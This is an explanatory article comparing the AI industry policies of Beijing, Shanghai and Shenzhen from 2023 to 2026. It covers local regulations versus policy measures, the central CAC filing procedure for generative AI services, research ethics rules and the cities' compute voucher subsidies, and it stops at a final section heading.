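# Beijing's municipal AI policies compared with those of Shanghai and Shenzhen

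## What AI policies did Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen issue?

Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, all centres of China's AI industry, issued policies in 2023 to promote large models, which are AI models, such as those behind chatbots, that are trained on very large amounts of data and can be used for many tasks. Beijing (here always the municipality, not the central government) announced 21 measures on "general AI" (通用人工智能) on 30 May 2023. In these policies the term mostly means large models and the research beyond them, though official translations often render it as "artificial general intelligence".

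Most of China's large language models came from Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, Shenzhen's province, according to a May 2023 Ministry of Science and Technology report described by Jin (2023) in *Beijing, Shanghai, and Shenzhen Bring Out Policies to Support AI Sector*. Beijing has the research institutes and many of the model developers. In 2025 it had over 2,500 AI companies, a core AI industry worth more than 450 billion yuan and 241 registered large models, the most in the country, according to Qianxian Media's *活力中国调研行｜北京全力打造全球人工智能创新高地* (2026). Shanghai has more than 10,000 "AI-related" companies and expected output above 550 billion yuan for 2025, Fan reports in *How Shanghai is pairing policy and clustering to scale artificial intelligence*. The two yuan figures are not directly comparable because Beijing's covers only the "core" industry. Shenzhen is known for making devices and using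 AI in them. Its authorities had also listed nearly 200 uses of AI in city administration and public services, according to Huanqiu (环球网).

### Policy measures and local regulations

A Chinese city can act on AI through either policy measures or local regulations. The city government or its departments issue policy measures under titles such as "several measures", "action plan" or "implementation plan". These documents set out what officials intend to build, fund or encourage, often for two or three years, and cannot override law. A local regulation is binding legislation passed by the city's people's congress or its standing committee. It normally stays in force until the legislature changes it, though it ranks below national law.

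Shenzhen and Shanghai already had AI regulations when the large-model policies of 2023 appeared. The standing committee of Shenzhen's people's congress passed its AI industry promotion regulation, *深圳经济特区人工智能产业促进条例* (2022), on 30 August 2022, and it took effect on 1 November. Four of its seven chapters are about building up the industry (research, infrastructure, new uses and general support), and one is about governance. According to Fan, Shanghai's regulation took effect in October 2022 and includes rules on the trading of algorithms and the use of data.

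Officials in both cities have linked later policy measures to these laws. Shanghai's departments presented their 2023 large-model measures as a way to implement the city's regulation. The Qianhai Authority, which runs a development zone in Shenzhen, cites both the Shenzhen regulation and the city's 2023–2024 action plan as grounds for its own AI support measures.

Beijing had no equivalent in 2023 and still seems to have none. Its legislature planned to write one in 2026, among 36 legislative topics for the year, according to GMT8 Press' *In 2026, Beijing plans to enact regulations…* (2026). *Beijing Daily*'s *北京市人大常委会召开会议 审议食品安全条例草案等议题* (2026) reports that a private economy regulation from the same programme went before the standing committee on 29 July, 10 September and 26 November, the last time as a second-review draft. The newspaper's accounts of those three sessions list no AI regulation,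 so Beijing will very probably end the year without one. Xiamen and Hangzhou released draft AI industry regulations for comment in July 2026, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

### Beijing's plan and its 21 measures

Beijing announced two documents at the close of the 2023 Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference, according to China Daily's *Beijing to establish AI innovation hub by 2025* (2023). The broader one, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Implementation Plan for Accelerating Development of a Globally Influential Artificial Intelligence Innovation Hub* (2023), sets out 16 tasks for 2023 to 2025 and covers the whole industry, from chips to recruiting researchers. According to Jin, its main target was for the core AI industry to grow by 10% a year, reaching 300 billion yuan by 2025.

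The 21 measures carry out the parts of that plan that matter most for large models. The Beijing Municipal Government's English version divides them into five parts and gives each measure only a few sentences.

The first part, measures 1 to 3, covers computing power. The city would draw on commercial cloud providers through a "computing power partnership", build new public computing centres, and manage different kinds of chips and clouds through one platform. This expands a single task in the plan. The consultation draft of the plan, *北京市加快建设具有全球影响力的人工智能创新策源地实施方案（2023-2025年）（征求意见稿）*, is more specific, placing the two main centres in Haidian and Chaoyang districts and providing for cooperation with Hebei, Shanxi and Inner Mongolia. Beijing also enlisted 39 partners, including Alibaba and Baidu, to help with computing power, models, data, applications and investment, according to the South China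 Morning Post's *Beijing enlists Chinese Big Tech firms Alibaba, Baidu to boost AI models*.

Measures 4 to 6 concern data. The plan's task on data is mostly about opening up what public bodies already hold. The measures add new collections of Chinese text for training models, trade in data through licensed exchanges, and a crowdsourcing platform where specialists label data in fine detail.

The third part, measures 7 to 11, is the technical core and combines tasks from three of the plan's five groups. It covers algorithms and more efficient training, tools for cleaning and reviewing training data, an open platform for evaluating models, and the software that lets models run on AI chips. Measure 11 best fits the phrase "general AI". It supports basic theory and alternative routes, including general agents, brain-inspired systems and embodied intelligence (AI that acts through robots or other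 machines).

The largest group of measures, 12 to 17, covers applications of AI, with one measure each for government services, medicine, scientific research, finance, autonomous driving and urban governance. These measures provide most of the detail on applications, which the plan covers in two general tasks. In finance, for example, the city would prioritise risk control, investment advice and customer support, and encourage banks and other institutions to disclose where they could use AI.

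Measures 18 to 21 come under the heading of "inclusive and prudent supervision", the official phrase for giving new industries room to develop while watching for risks. They cover pilots in parts of Zhongguancun (Beijing's technology zone), help for firms with the security assessment and filing that central rules require, data protection, and research ethics. The ethics measure is easy to miss in English because the official translation uses the phrase "principles and codes of conduct in scientific activities". The Chinese draft uses just 伦理 ("ethics") for the matching task in the plan.

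Much of the plan, including recruitment, start-up incubation and the design of Chinese chips, does not appear in the measures. The English version of the measures also gives no sums of money or deadlines. It is best read as a list of directions for city departments, which then had to find budgets and write the detailed rules.

### Shanghai's 11 measures and Shenzhen's action plan

In June 2023, Jin compared the three cities and, for Shanghai, listed a policy to attract private investment, including in AI infrastructure. On 7 November 2023, five bodies issued Shanghai's large-model policy, *上海市推动人工智能大模型创新发展若干措施（2023-2025年）* (2023), which sets out 11 measures to promote innovation in large models. The document is dated 20 October and took effect on the day it was issued.

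Shanghai's measures fall into four groups. Two are meant to support innovation, by rewarding developers for major results and building a centre to test models for performance, security, ethics and compatibility. Three cover computing power (including a subsidy for renting it), chips with matching software, and text and other training data. To supply the data, the city planned an alliance of data holders and a dedicated section of the Shanghai Data Exchange. Two more cover applications, the second only in science. The last four cover clusters of companies and skilled staff, open-source work, regulatory guidance and investment.

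Shanghai's measures cover largely the same subjects as Beijing's, but they are more commercial and more specific about how they would be carried out. They name Pudong and Xuhui as districts for large-model clusters, and have state-owned enterprises and institutions open their operations to large models, with preference for products that have passed testing. One of Shanghai's 11 measures deals with supervision, compared with four of Beijing's 21. Shanghai's covers helping firms comply with central rules and exploring new forms of regulation inside the clusters.

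On 31 May 2023, one day after Beijing, Shenzhen issued an action plan for "high-quality development and high-level application" of AI in 2023 and 2024, along with a first list of city uses for AI and plans for a group of AI funds intended to total 100 billion yuan (Yang Xuecong, Yang Yangteng and colleagues, 2023, *人工智能产业布局提速*). The plan's six areas include computing clusters, core technologies and products, industrial concentration, and the supply of data and talent, according to Jin.

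### Which departments led

Beijing's Science and Technology Commission shaped the 2023 plan but was not solely responsible for it. The commission posted the consultation draft on its website with a drafting note, *关于《北京市加快建设具有全球影响力的人工智能创新策源地实施方案（2023-2025年）》的起草说明*, and the municipal government issued the final text. The draft placed the city's AI task force under the vice-mayor responsible for science and technology.

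By 2024 more agencies shared the work. The Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform wrote the *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+" (2024-2025)* (2024) with the Science and Technology Commission and the Bureau of Economy and Information Technology. "AI+" is the official label for bringing AI into other industries, and the plan explicitly builds on both 2023 documents. It put the science commission in charge of AI for research, spatial computing and joint development platforms, and the economy bureau in charge of robotics, industrial uses, marketing and commercial applications. The Party's cyberspace office in the city shared responsibility for content security with the police. In April 2025 the economy bureau also issued its own plan for software companies that build AI applications, as Beijing Daily reported in *Beijing Unveils Eight Measures to Boost AI's Support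 for Real Economy* (2025).

The lead agency is clearer in Shanghai. The Economy and Informatization Commission is listed first among the five signatories of the 2023 measures, and its office distributed them. The other signatories were the Development and Reform Commission, the Science and Technology Commission, the Finance Bureau and the municipal Party committee's cyberspace office. The last two matter in practice because the Finance Bureau controls money and the cyberspace office deals with online content.

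Shenzhen's Industry and Information Technology Bureau has released the city's main AI documents since 2024. Its 2025–2026 action plan, reproduced in full by Laoyaoba, lists the bureau first among the responsible bodies for ten of the 18 tasks and as a participant in four more. Other bodies are responsible for the remaining four, which cover city services, industry data, cross-border data and university teaching.

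Beijing first handled large models through research policy, while Shanghai and Shenzhen used industrial policy. The difference has narrowed since 2024 because Beijing's economic planners now lead its general AI plans.

### What followed, up to December 2026

Beijing's 2023–2025 plan has expired, and its successor is the action plan for building an "AI innovation hub" (Beijing Municipal Government, *A Visual Guide to Beijing's Action Plan for Building an AI Innovation Hub*, 2026). Yang Xiuling, head of the Development and Reform Commission, presented the new plan's nine "actions" on 5 January 2026 (Wang Nan, *China City News*, 2026). Like the earlier plan, it covers computing power, data, core technology, applications and safety governance. It adds separate actions for AI for science, embodied intelligence and open source.

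Beijing's new targets are much larger than its old ones. Within about two years, the city wants a core AI industry of more than 1 trillion yuan, a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips and at least 100 benchmark applications. The industry had already reached about 450 billion yuan, well above the old goal of 300 billion, but reaching 1 trillion in two years would require growth of nearly 50% a year. Beijing's five-year plan for advanced industry, published on 9 September 2026, also aims to make AI a trillion-yuan industry but allows more time, as it runs to 2030, according to Beijing News' *北京发布“十五五”时期高精尖产业发展规划和数字经济发展规划* (2026).

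Beijing has issued separate plans for AI for science. It issued one for 2025–2027 in July 2025 and another for 2026–2028 on 30 June 2026. Hua Ling (2026) wrote in *北京重磅发布AI赋能科学研究实施方案* that the second plan came from a leading group of the municipal Party committee and has 18 tasks.

Shanghai added new policies before its 2023 measures ran out. In July 2025 it introduced "AI+" measures to cut the cost of computing power, models and data, and a month later it issued measures on AI in manufacturing and embodied intelligence, according to Fan. These newer policies were meant to get companies using models at scale, whereas the 2023 measures were meant to get models built.

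Of the three cities, Shenzhen has revised its plans most often. Its industry bureau published a new action plan on 30 July 2024 (Shenzhen Daily, *SZ unveils action plan to boost AI development*, 2024), in which Luo and Chen count 22 measures (*Shenzhen, China's AI Pioneer*, 2024). On 18 December 2024 the bureau announced financial incentives for training and using models, effective immediately for two years (Shenzhen Daily, *City unveils new incentives to lead in AI industry*, 2024). The 2025–2026 action plan followed on 3 March 2025. Unless extended, the incentives will lapse around 18 December 2026, the same month the plan ends.

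The table sets out the main documents in order of date. "Policy" covers plans and measures alike.

| City | Document | Date | Issuer | Legal kind | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | AI industry promotion regulation | Passed 30 Aug 2022 | People's congress standing committee | Local regulation | From 1 Nov 2022 |
| Shanghai | AI industry promotion regulation | 2022 | People's congress standing committee | Local regulation | From Oct 2022 |
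| Beijing | AI innovation hub implementation plan | 30 May 2023 | Municipal government | Policy | 2023–2025 |
| Beijing | 21 measures on general AI | Announced 30 May 2023 | Municipal government | Policy | From May 2023 |
| Shenzhen | AI development and application plan | 31 May 2023 | City authorities | Policy | 2023–2024 |
| Shanghai | 11 large-model measures | Dated 20 Oct, issued 7 Nov 2023 | Economy and Informatization Commission and four others | Policy | 2023–2025 |
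| Beijing | "AI+" action plan | 18 July 2024, public 26 July | Development and Reform Commission and partners | Policy | 2024–2025 |
| Shenzhen | Action plan with 22 measures | 30 July 2024 | Industry and Information Technology Bureau | Policy | From July 2024 |
| Shenzhen | Financial incentives for AI | 18 Dec 2024 | Industry and Information Technology Bureau | Policy | Two years |
| Shenzhen | AI pioneer city action plan | 3 Mar 2025 | Industry and Information Technology Bureau | Policy | 2025–2026 |
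| Shanghai | "AI+" cost-cutting measures | July 2025 | City authorities | Policy | From July 2025 |
| Beijing | AI innovation hub action plan | 5 Jan 2026 | Presented by the Development and Reform Commission | Policy | About two years |
| Beijing | AI-for-science implementation plan | 30 June 2026 | Municipal Party committee leading group | Policy | 2026–2028 |

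## What do the central authorities decide, and what is left to the cities?

Central authorities decide which generative AI services firms may offer the Chinese public, and on what terms. The cities decide what to fund and build, and how much to help firms meet those terms. The two most important central bodies are the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content and public generative AI services, and the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), which handles research policy and research ethics.

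China has no single AI law that sets out what the central authorities decide and what is left to the cities. The State Council (the central government's cabinet) and the national legislature both included comprehensive AI legislation in their 2026 plans, but it had not appeared by early November, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). For now, the general law on law-making and ministry rules limit what the cities can do.

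### The order of legal documents

The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) ranks the constitution first, followed by laws and then the State Council's administrative regulations. Local regulations and ministry rules both rank below these.

| Kind of document | Who makes it | Example on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law, which now has clauses on AI |
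| Administrative regulation | State Council | Network data security regulation of 2024 |
| Ministry rule | Ministries and some other central bodies | Interim Measures on generative AI |
| Local regulation | A city's people's congress or its standing committee | Shanghai's and Shenzhen's AI industry regulations |
| Policy measures | A city government or its departments | Beijing's 21 measures |

The Legislation Law does not cover policy measures, which have less legal force than a city government's formal rules. Even those rules cannot reduce people's rights or add to their duties without a basis in higher law. Beijing's 21 measures therefore cannot excuse a company from a central requirement.

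Ministries are similarly restricted because their rules must implement a law or a State Council decision. The Interim Measures accordingly begin by naming four national laws as their basis. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposed moving algorithm filing and security assessment from ministry rules into higher-ranking legislation to give them more authority (interview with Chen Lei, *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法*, *Legal Daily*, 2026).

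### When a local regulation conflicts with a ministry rule

Neither a local regulation nor a ministry rule automatically prevails over the other. If it is unclear which applies, the State Council considers the question. It can decide for the local regulation by itself, but if it favours the ministry rule, it must send the matter to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress.

If Shanghai's legislature let chatbots in one industrial park launch before completing the CAC's procedure, the State Council could uphold Shanghai's exception on its own, but it would need a Standing Committee decision to uphold the CAC's rule. On paper, this gives a city with a local regulation real grounds to argue for an exception. Beijing lacks those grounds because it has only policy measures on AI.

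Most corrections to city regulations probably happen well before a formal ruling. A city must send a new regulation to the central authorities within 30 days of promulgating it. Reviewers who find a legal problem can send a written opinion to the city's legislature, which then has two months to respond. Companies and citizens can also ask for a review. The State Council checks local legislation too, but its mandate is much narrower than the Standing Committee's, according to NPC Observer's *State Council Modernizes Mechanism for Overseeing Local Lawmaking and Administrative Rulemaking*.

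Since late 2012 the Standing Committee's legal staff have pressed issuing bodies to amend or repeal more than 27,000 documents, as Liu Shuo (2026) reported for Xinhua in *全国人大常委会将推进制定备案审查专门法律*. That figure covers every policy field, so it shows how the system usually works but not how often AI rules cause problems.

### The extra powers of Shenzhen and Pudong

Beijing and Shanghai rank as provinces, and their legislatures can regulate any local matter as long as their rules do not contradict national laws or administrative regulations. They can also legislate on most subjects before a national law exists. If a national law follows, any local provisions that contradict it become void.

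Shenzhen belongs to Guangdong province but has much more power to legislate than an ordinary city of its rank. An ordinary city can legislate on matters such as urban development, environmental protection, heritage and community-level governance, and the province must approve its legislation. An AI industry law would not fit easily under any of these subjects.

Shenzhen can get around this because it is a special economic zone, an area the central government set up to try out economic reforms. Under an authorisation from the National People's Congress, the city's legislature can make regulations for the zone that depart from national laws and administrative regulations. Where they differ, the city's rules apply inside the zone, which has covered the whole city since 2010. Shenzhen's 2022 AI regulation is of this kind, as the words "special economic zone" in its Chinese title indicate.

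Shenzhen must explain each departure when it reports a regulation to the central authorities. The National People's Congress can annul a regulation that goes beyond the authorisation or withdraw the authorisation.

Shanghai has a comparable power for one district, Pudong, under a 2021 authorisation from the Standing Committee. The Legislation Law requires Shanghai to explain any departures from national law in its Pudong regulations, which implies that some are allowed. Shanghai's 2022 AI regulation does not use this power; it is an ordinary local regulation that covers the whole city. Beijing has no such power, so its planned AI regulation will have to stay within national law.

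### Which AI services the CAC's rules cover

The main central rule is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), issued jointly by the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other central bodies, including the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It applies to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Companies that offer a model through a programming interface (API) also count as service providers.

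The rule does not apply to organisations that research, develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A laboratory can train a model, and a bank can use one internally, without going through the CAC. The CAC's draft of 11 April 2023 had no such clear exemption. According to *平衡与发展*, by the lawyers Duan Zhichao, Cai Kemeng and Jin Jin (2023), the CAC added the exemption after public comments, and this greatly reduced the burden on companies still developing models.

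The exemption leaves the cities a great deal of freedom, because most of what they support, such as computing centres, training data and basic research, comes before a public launch. But a provider's duties also cover how it trained the model. It must use lawfully obtained data, respect intellectual property and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. A city that supplies poor or unlawful training data could therefore cause problems for a company later.

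Only services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity" need security assessment and filing, according to *China*, Digital Policy Alert's unofficial translation of the rule. The phrase refers to services that could influence public opinion or move people to act together. The Interim Measures do not define it, but regulators read it broadly. Lawyers and industry insiders told Bit Wise, the pseudonymous writer of *sb 1047 with socialist characteristics*, that it generally covers all public-facing generative AI, and perhaps some products for businesses.

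### How a Beijing chatbot gets approved

The steps below are for a Beijing company that has trained its own model and wants to release a chatbot. They follow Guangdong's procedure, which the Guangzhou industry bureau sets out in *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, and Beijing's may differ in detail.

1. The company asks the provincial-level cyberspace office for the filing form. Because Beijing ranks as a province, this is the city's own office.
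2. The company tests its model and prepares a security assessment report, user agreement, privacy policy, data-labelling rules, list of blocked keywords and set of test questions. It also provides test accounts, some with its extra content filters switched on and some without them.
3. The local office checks the papers and runs its own safety tests. If it finds problems, the company has to correct the papers or adjust the model and submit again.
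4. The local office sends the application to the CAC, which reviews the papers a second time and makes its own technical assessment. If the CAC is satisfied, the company receives a filing number. If not, the company has to start the filing again.
5. After launch, the company displays the model's name and filing number, and labels the content that the chatbot generates.

A Shenzhen company goes through Guangdong's provincial office at the third step, so Shenzhen's special legislative power gives it no separate route.

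The local office has more authority when the Beijing company builds its chatbot on another firm's model that has already completed filing. The chatbot then needs only "registration", which the local office handles. The CAC counted 1,245 filed services and 955 registered ones by 31 October 2026 (国家网信办, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026). In September and October, local offices registered 224 products, while 133 completed filing with the CAC. More new products are now getting through on a local decision than through CAC filing, but only because the CAC has already accepted the models they are built on.

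Researchers have disagreed about whether filing is a formality. According to Bit Wise, Angela Huyue Zhang reported lawyers' observations that many firms merely register their assessments with local offices, whereas Matt Sheehan found that regulators withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. The evidence favours Sheehan. Lawyers interviewed for Bit Wise in 2024 described repeated rounds of testing and adjustment before launch, and under Guangdong's guide two levels of government likewise test or assess the model. The authorities publish only successful filings, so outsiders don't know how many companies gave up or how long they waited.

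Some interviewees said the local offices tested models themselves, while others said they only forwarded documents. Practice may have varied by province, as Bit Wise suggests. In Guangdong, at least, the local office does test models.

On 9 November 2026, the CAC opened a single online system for filing generative AI, algorithms and blockchain services, which it announced in *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026). Before that, companies submitted their generative AI filings offline at the provincial-level office. The CAC's announcement of 20 November still directs companies to local offices, so the division of work between central and local authorities has probably not changed.

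### How the cities help with filing

Beijing (measure 19) and Shanghai (measure 10) promise to help companies with this process, but neither city waives any part of it. Shanghai gives more detail, promising regular contact and compliance guidance for services powered by large models, and says it will get companies to complete the required procedures.

The order of events explains some of the difference in wording. Companies already had to file certain algorithms under a 2022 rule, and the CAC published its generative AI draft in April 2023. It adopted the Interim Measures internally on 23 May, a week before Beijing announced its own measures. The seven central bodies issued the Interim Measures on 10 July, and they took effect on 15 August. Beijing was therefore preparing companies for a system whose final text was not yet public. Shanghai issued its measures in October, so it could refer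 to a system already in force and use the same terms.

Beijing now has a telephone line for filing advice and applications, and 325 services from the city had completed filing by 28 October 2026, according to 京报网's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). That is about a quarter of the national total. Guangdong had 266 by 24 November, as 第一财经 reported in *广东省新增36款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). These numbers reflect where developers are more than the quality of the guidance.

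Many districts go further and pay companies for getting through. The Zhiqing Rican team's *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南*, a private guide to filing, collects the offers:

- In Beijing, the Economic-Technological Development Area offers 1 million yuan to a company that newly completes generative AI filing, and Huairou district offers 500,000 yuan.
- In Shanghai, Xuhui district offers up to 5 million yuan in total per company for filings and registrations.
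- In Shenzhen, Longhua district offers 500,000 yuan per filed model, up to 2 million yuan a year for one organisation. Longgang's offer is similar.

These are the sums the districts offer, which may differ from what they have paid. The CAC decides whether a model passes, and local governments use that decision to determine which companies qualify for the rewards.

### Research ethics, pilot zones and "AI Plus"

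MOST's rules apply earlier, at the research stage. In autumn 2023 MOST and nine other central bodies issued trial measures on ethics review in science and technology, which took effect on 1 December. Universities, institutes and companies that do research in ethically sensitive fields must set up an ethics committee to review it. Outside experts must then check the committee's decisions on a short list of riskier work, which includes algorithm models that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems for uses that put safety or health at risk. Research that the Interim Measures do not cover because it never reaches the public may therefore still need an ethics review.

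MOST also runs the national pilot zones for "new-generation" AI and named all three cities as zones in 2019. It asks them to demonstrate new uses of AI, try out policies and study AI's social effects. The title brings recognition but does not suspend any central rule. Under the Legislation Law, the State Council can suspend parts of its own regulations in a particular place for a limited time, but MOST cannot do so by naming a pilot zone.

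The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) lost some of its influence over industry in the government reorganisation of March 2023, two months before Beijing's measures. A new Party body, the Central Science and Technology Commission, took over the overall direction of science policy, with MOST as its administrative office. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology took over from MOST high-tech industry policy and the guidance of national technology parks, including Zhongguancun, where Beijing planned its regulatory pilots. The industry ministry had already set up its own AI pilot areas in Pudong and Shenzhen in 2019 and in Beijing in 2021, and in August 2025 it published draft ethics rules specifically for AI. A city that wants central backing for an AI project now has at least as much reason to approach the industry ministry as MOST.

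The State Council's "AI Plus" opinions of August 2025 set the general direction for all these bodies. They call for AI in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation, and set a target of more than 70% penetration for new smart devices and AI agents by 2027. The opinions are a policy document, not an administrative regulation, so they do not change who must file. However, they give city departments a strong reason to present their spending as part of a national campaign.

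### Do cities try out policies that the centre later adopts?

On large models, the central government has so far mostly acted first and the cities have followed. People often describe Chinese policy as working in the opposite order, with cities experimenting and the central government adopting what works. Zhi makes a version of this argument for AI, suggesting that local and experimental legislation can provide experience for a future national law, which is a reasonable hope.

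Filing is the clearest example of a central policy that did not come from the cities. The CAC had the basic tool in 2022 and a draft for generative AI in April 2023, before any of the three cities issued its large-model policy. The CAC also adopted the text of the research exemption before Beijing announced its 21 measures, so it probably did not take the exemption from Beijing's friendlier approach, although officials may have talked privately. The shared phrase "inclusive and prudent" is not evidence of borrowing either, since the State Council had already used it in a 2019 regulation on the business environment.

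"AI Plus" is a less obvious case. Premier Li Qiang announced an initiative by that name in the annual government work report in March 2024. Beijing published its "AI+" plan in July 2024 and Shanghai its "AI+" measures in July 2025. The cities thus worked out details for a central slogan before the State Council issued a fuller national version in its opinions. The State Council may have learned from the cities, but the dates alone don't prove it.

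The best candidate for a local experiment is Shenzhen's regulation of self-driving cars. In June 2022, Shenzhen used its special-zone power to pass a regulation on intelligent connected vehicles, which covered road access and accident liability when national traffic law had no provisions for driverless cars. In November 2023, the industry ministry and three other central bodies launched a national pilot programme for highly automated vehicles. Shenzhen went first, but the ministries chose a limited pilot and did not turn its regulation into national law, and several other cities were testing such cars at the same time.

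## How does each city help pay for computing power?

Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen all make computing power cheaper by building computing centres, pooling capacity on shared platforms, and subsidising part of the price users pay to rent it. The rental subsidies mostly come as compute vouchers (算力券), which Shenzhen calls training vouchers (训力券).

Measures 1 to 3 of Beijing's 2023 policy cover only building and pooling computing power, and set no subsidy rate. The city's economy bureau introduced the computing voucher in separate notices and has changed its terms every year since 2024.

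### Computing centres and shared platforms

Beijing started building its AI Public Computing Platform on 15 September 2023, less than four months after announcing the measures. A first cluster of 3,500 petaflops (a petaflop is a quadrillion calculations per second) was running by March 2024, and the platform has since grown to 10,000 petaflops, according to Beijing Daily (2025). China Daily (2026) reported that the city aims to have about 200,000 petaflops by 2027, partly from clusters in Hebei and Tianjin and from sites in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia and Qinghai.

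Capacity figures are hard to compare. In November 2026 Beijing Business Today described a 5,000-petaflop platform in Yizhuang, a south-eastern suburb, as the city's largest, although Beijing Daily had already reported that another platform had twice that capacity. The two newspapers may be counting differently, since a chip's rating depends on the numerical precision of the calculation.

Beijing's 2024–2027 computing plan is meant to replace fragmented facilities with large clusters, according to China Policy's *Beijing is stepping up AI hub ambitions*. A companion plan from the economy bureau, *北京市存量数据中心优化工作方案（2024-2027年）*, calls the existing data centres "old, small and scattered". Owners can get either money to make a centre more energy-efficient or help to convert it for AI, but not both.

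Shanghai's 2023 measures gave both suppliers and users of computing power a reason to join the city's scheduling platform. The Economy and Informatization Commission offered a reward to companies that finished AI computing facilities by the end of 2024 and let the city schedule their capacity. Model developers could get up to 10% off their rent for computing power, but only for capacity scheduled this way. The platform had 140,000 petaflops by March 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *Every year, Shanghai allocates 1 billion RMB worth of computing power vouchers* (2026).

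Shenzhen relies more on companies to build computing centres. Its computing plan for 2024 and 2025 targeted 25,000 petaflops of AI computing by 2025, to come from market-led centres, telecom operators and expansions of two public facilities, the Pengcheng Cloud Brain and the national supercomputing centre. The plan also encouraged companies to build or rent "compute enclaves" in other cities. In the Qianhai district, builders of a computing centre or scheduling platform costing at least 100 million yuan can receive 5% of the previous year's investment in cash, up to 20 million yuan in total, under the Shenzhen Qianhai Management Bureau's *Certain Measures of the Qianhai Shenzhen-Hong Kong Modern Service Industry Cooperation Zone* (2024).

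### Beijing's vouchers

Beijing's first citywide rounds of computing subsidies moved from small grants for many firms to large grants for a few. In the 2024 round, software and manufacturing firms could claim up to 20% of the cost of a computing contract, capped at 2 million yuan a year. The 2025 round kept the 20% rate but raised the cap to 30 million yuan. It also set minimum purchases too high for most start-ups, at 80 million yuan of computing for developers of large models and for platforms that sell access to them, and 20 million yuan for developers of general AI agents.

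The 2026 round has four tracks, and an applicant may choose only one:

- "New-type" research institutes, a category of publicly backed but flexibly run laboratories, can get up to 50%, with a limit of 30 million yuan.
- Companies with priority projects and at least 20 million yuan of computing contracts can get up to 20%, with a limit of 5 million.
- Open-source projects can get up to 20%, with a limit of 1 million.
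- Models newly filed or registered since 1 January 2026 can get up to 10%, with a limit of 300,000 yuan.

A company with a large training bill can therefore get much less from the city than it could in 2025, while research institutes can get far more. Applicants must rent from an unrelated supplier, and storage and networking don't count. They cannot take other city money for the same computing, but they can add district and national money as long as total public support stays within 50% of the approved cost.

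In September 2026 Beijing's Science and Technology Commission added its own "compute innovation voucher" for small technology firms. The voucher covers up to 25% of a contract, with a yearly limit of 500,000 yuan for firms in recognised incubators and 200,000 yuan for others, Beijing Youth Daily reported.

Some of Beijing's districts offer more than the city does. The Economic-Technological Development Area, which includes Yizhuang, issues 100 million yuan of vouchers a year. Under its guide for early 2026, *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南*, the vouchers cover up to 30% of a firm's spending on AI chips, with a limit of 20 million yuan a year. A draft from October 2025 for the city's "sub-centre" in the east also proposes 30%, but with a limit of only 500,000 yuan.

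Zhongguancun Science City, in Haidian district, proposed the most generous rate for ordinary companies in a consultation draft of February 2025. Developers would get back up to 50% of what they spend on domestic compute, meaning computing power from Chinese-designed chips. The yearly limit would be 20 million yuan, which officials could relax for major projects, and the total budget would be 300 million yuan a year. The final terms may differ.

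### Shanghai's vouchers

In July 2025 Shanghai replaced its modest 10% with a much larger offer. The Economy and Informatization Commission's measures provide 600 million yuan of compute vouchers and let the city cover up to 30% of rent. (Some English-language reports gave 6 billion yuan. The city's own summary, *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025), confirms 600 million, or about $84 million.)

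Combined city and district subsidies can cover up to 100% of the cost of renting computing power for at most one year. The principle is to "subsidise early, subsidise small", which helps new companies through their first experiments. In designated "AI towns", eligible companies can also get vouchers worth 1 million yuan that cover up to the full price. The city also promises to recommend applicants for a national voucher.

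The measures set no per-firm limit on the 30%, but districts can set one. Qingpu district's October 2026 notice offers up to 30% of computing costs for research and development, capped at 15 million yuan a year.

Shanghai has since added money for particular industries. On 17 July 2026 it announced up to 40 million yuan for companies that lease computing power from third parties to develop and deploy industrial models and agents, according to Yicai Global (2026). In an August 2026 plan to encourage private investment, the city promised further computing subsidies and vouchers.

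### Shenzhen's vouchers

Shenzhen started with a higher subsidy rate and a low limit. The innovation bureau's *2024年度深圳市训力券申请指南* (2024) allowed companies, universities and research institutes to cover up to 50% of a computing contract with vouchers. Small and medium-sized companies could get up to 3 million yuan a year, and larger ones up to 2 million. A company less than a year old could cover 60% in its first year if it spent at least 500,000 yuan.

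Shenzhen's December 2024 incentives set aside up to 500 million yuan a year for training vouchers. A later guide from the city's innovation bureau (深圳市科技创新局, 2025) limits each company to 10 million yuan, regardless of size. The rates are still 50% and 60%, but every applicant must now spend at least 500,000 yuan. If all recipients reached the limit, the yearly budget would cover 50 of them.

Shenzhen's training vouchers now pay only for training and for test runs of the resulting models. The city has a separate "model voucher" for buying access to finished models. Under the industry bureau's 2026 rules, this voucher covers up to 30% of the cost, normally to a maximum of 1 million yuan.

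### Support for Chinese chips

All three cities use computing subsidies to build demand for domestic compute, though at different points. Beijing proposed in 2024 to help local firms buy Chinese-made AI chips for computing services, according to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing to push subsidies for local firms to buy China-made chips*. Beijing's 2026 voucher excludes equipment that national authorities have declared a security risk or advised against using, which could rule out some foreign chips. Shanghai offers up to 10% towards building facilities based on domestic technology.

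Shenzhen's industry bureau supports centres that move companies' AI applications onto Chinese chips and software. It covers up to 30% of what each company would pay, with a limit of 1.5 million yuan. Computing rent can now make up half of the eligible cost, compared with a fifth under the earlier rules. Help with moving software may matter more than a discount on Chinese chips, because a developer whose software runs only on foreign chips cannot use the discount.

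### Who applies, who is paid and when

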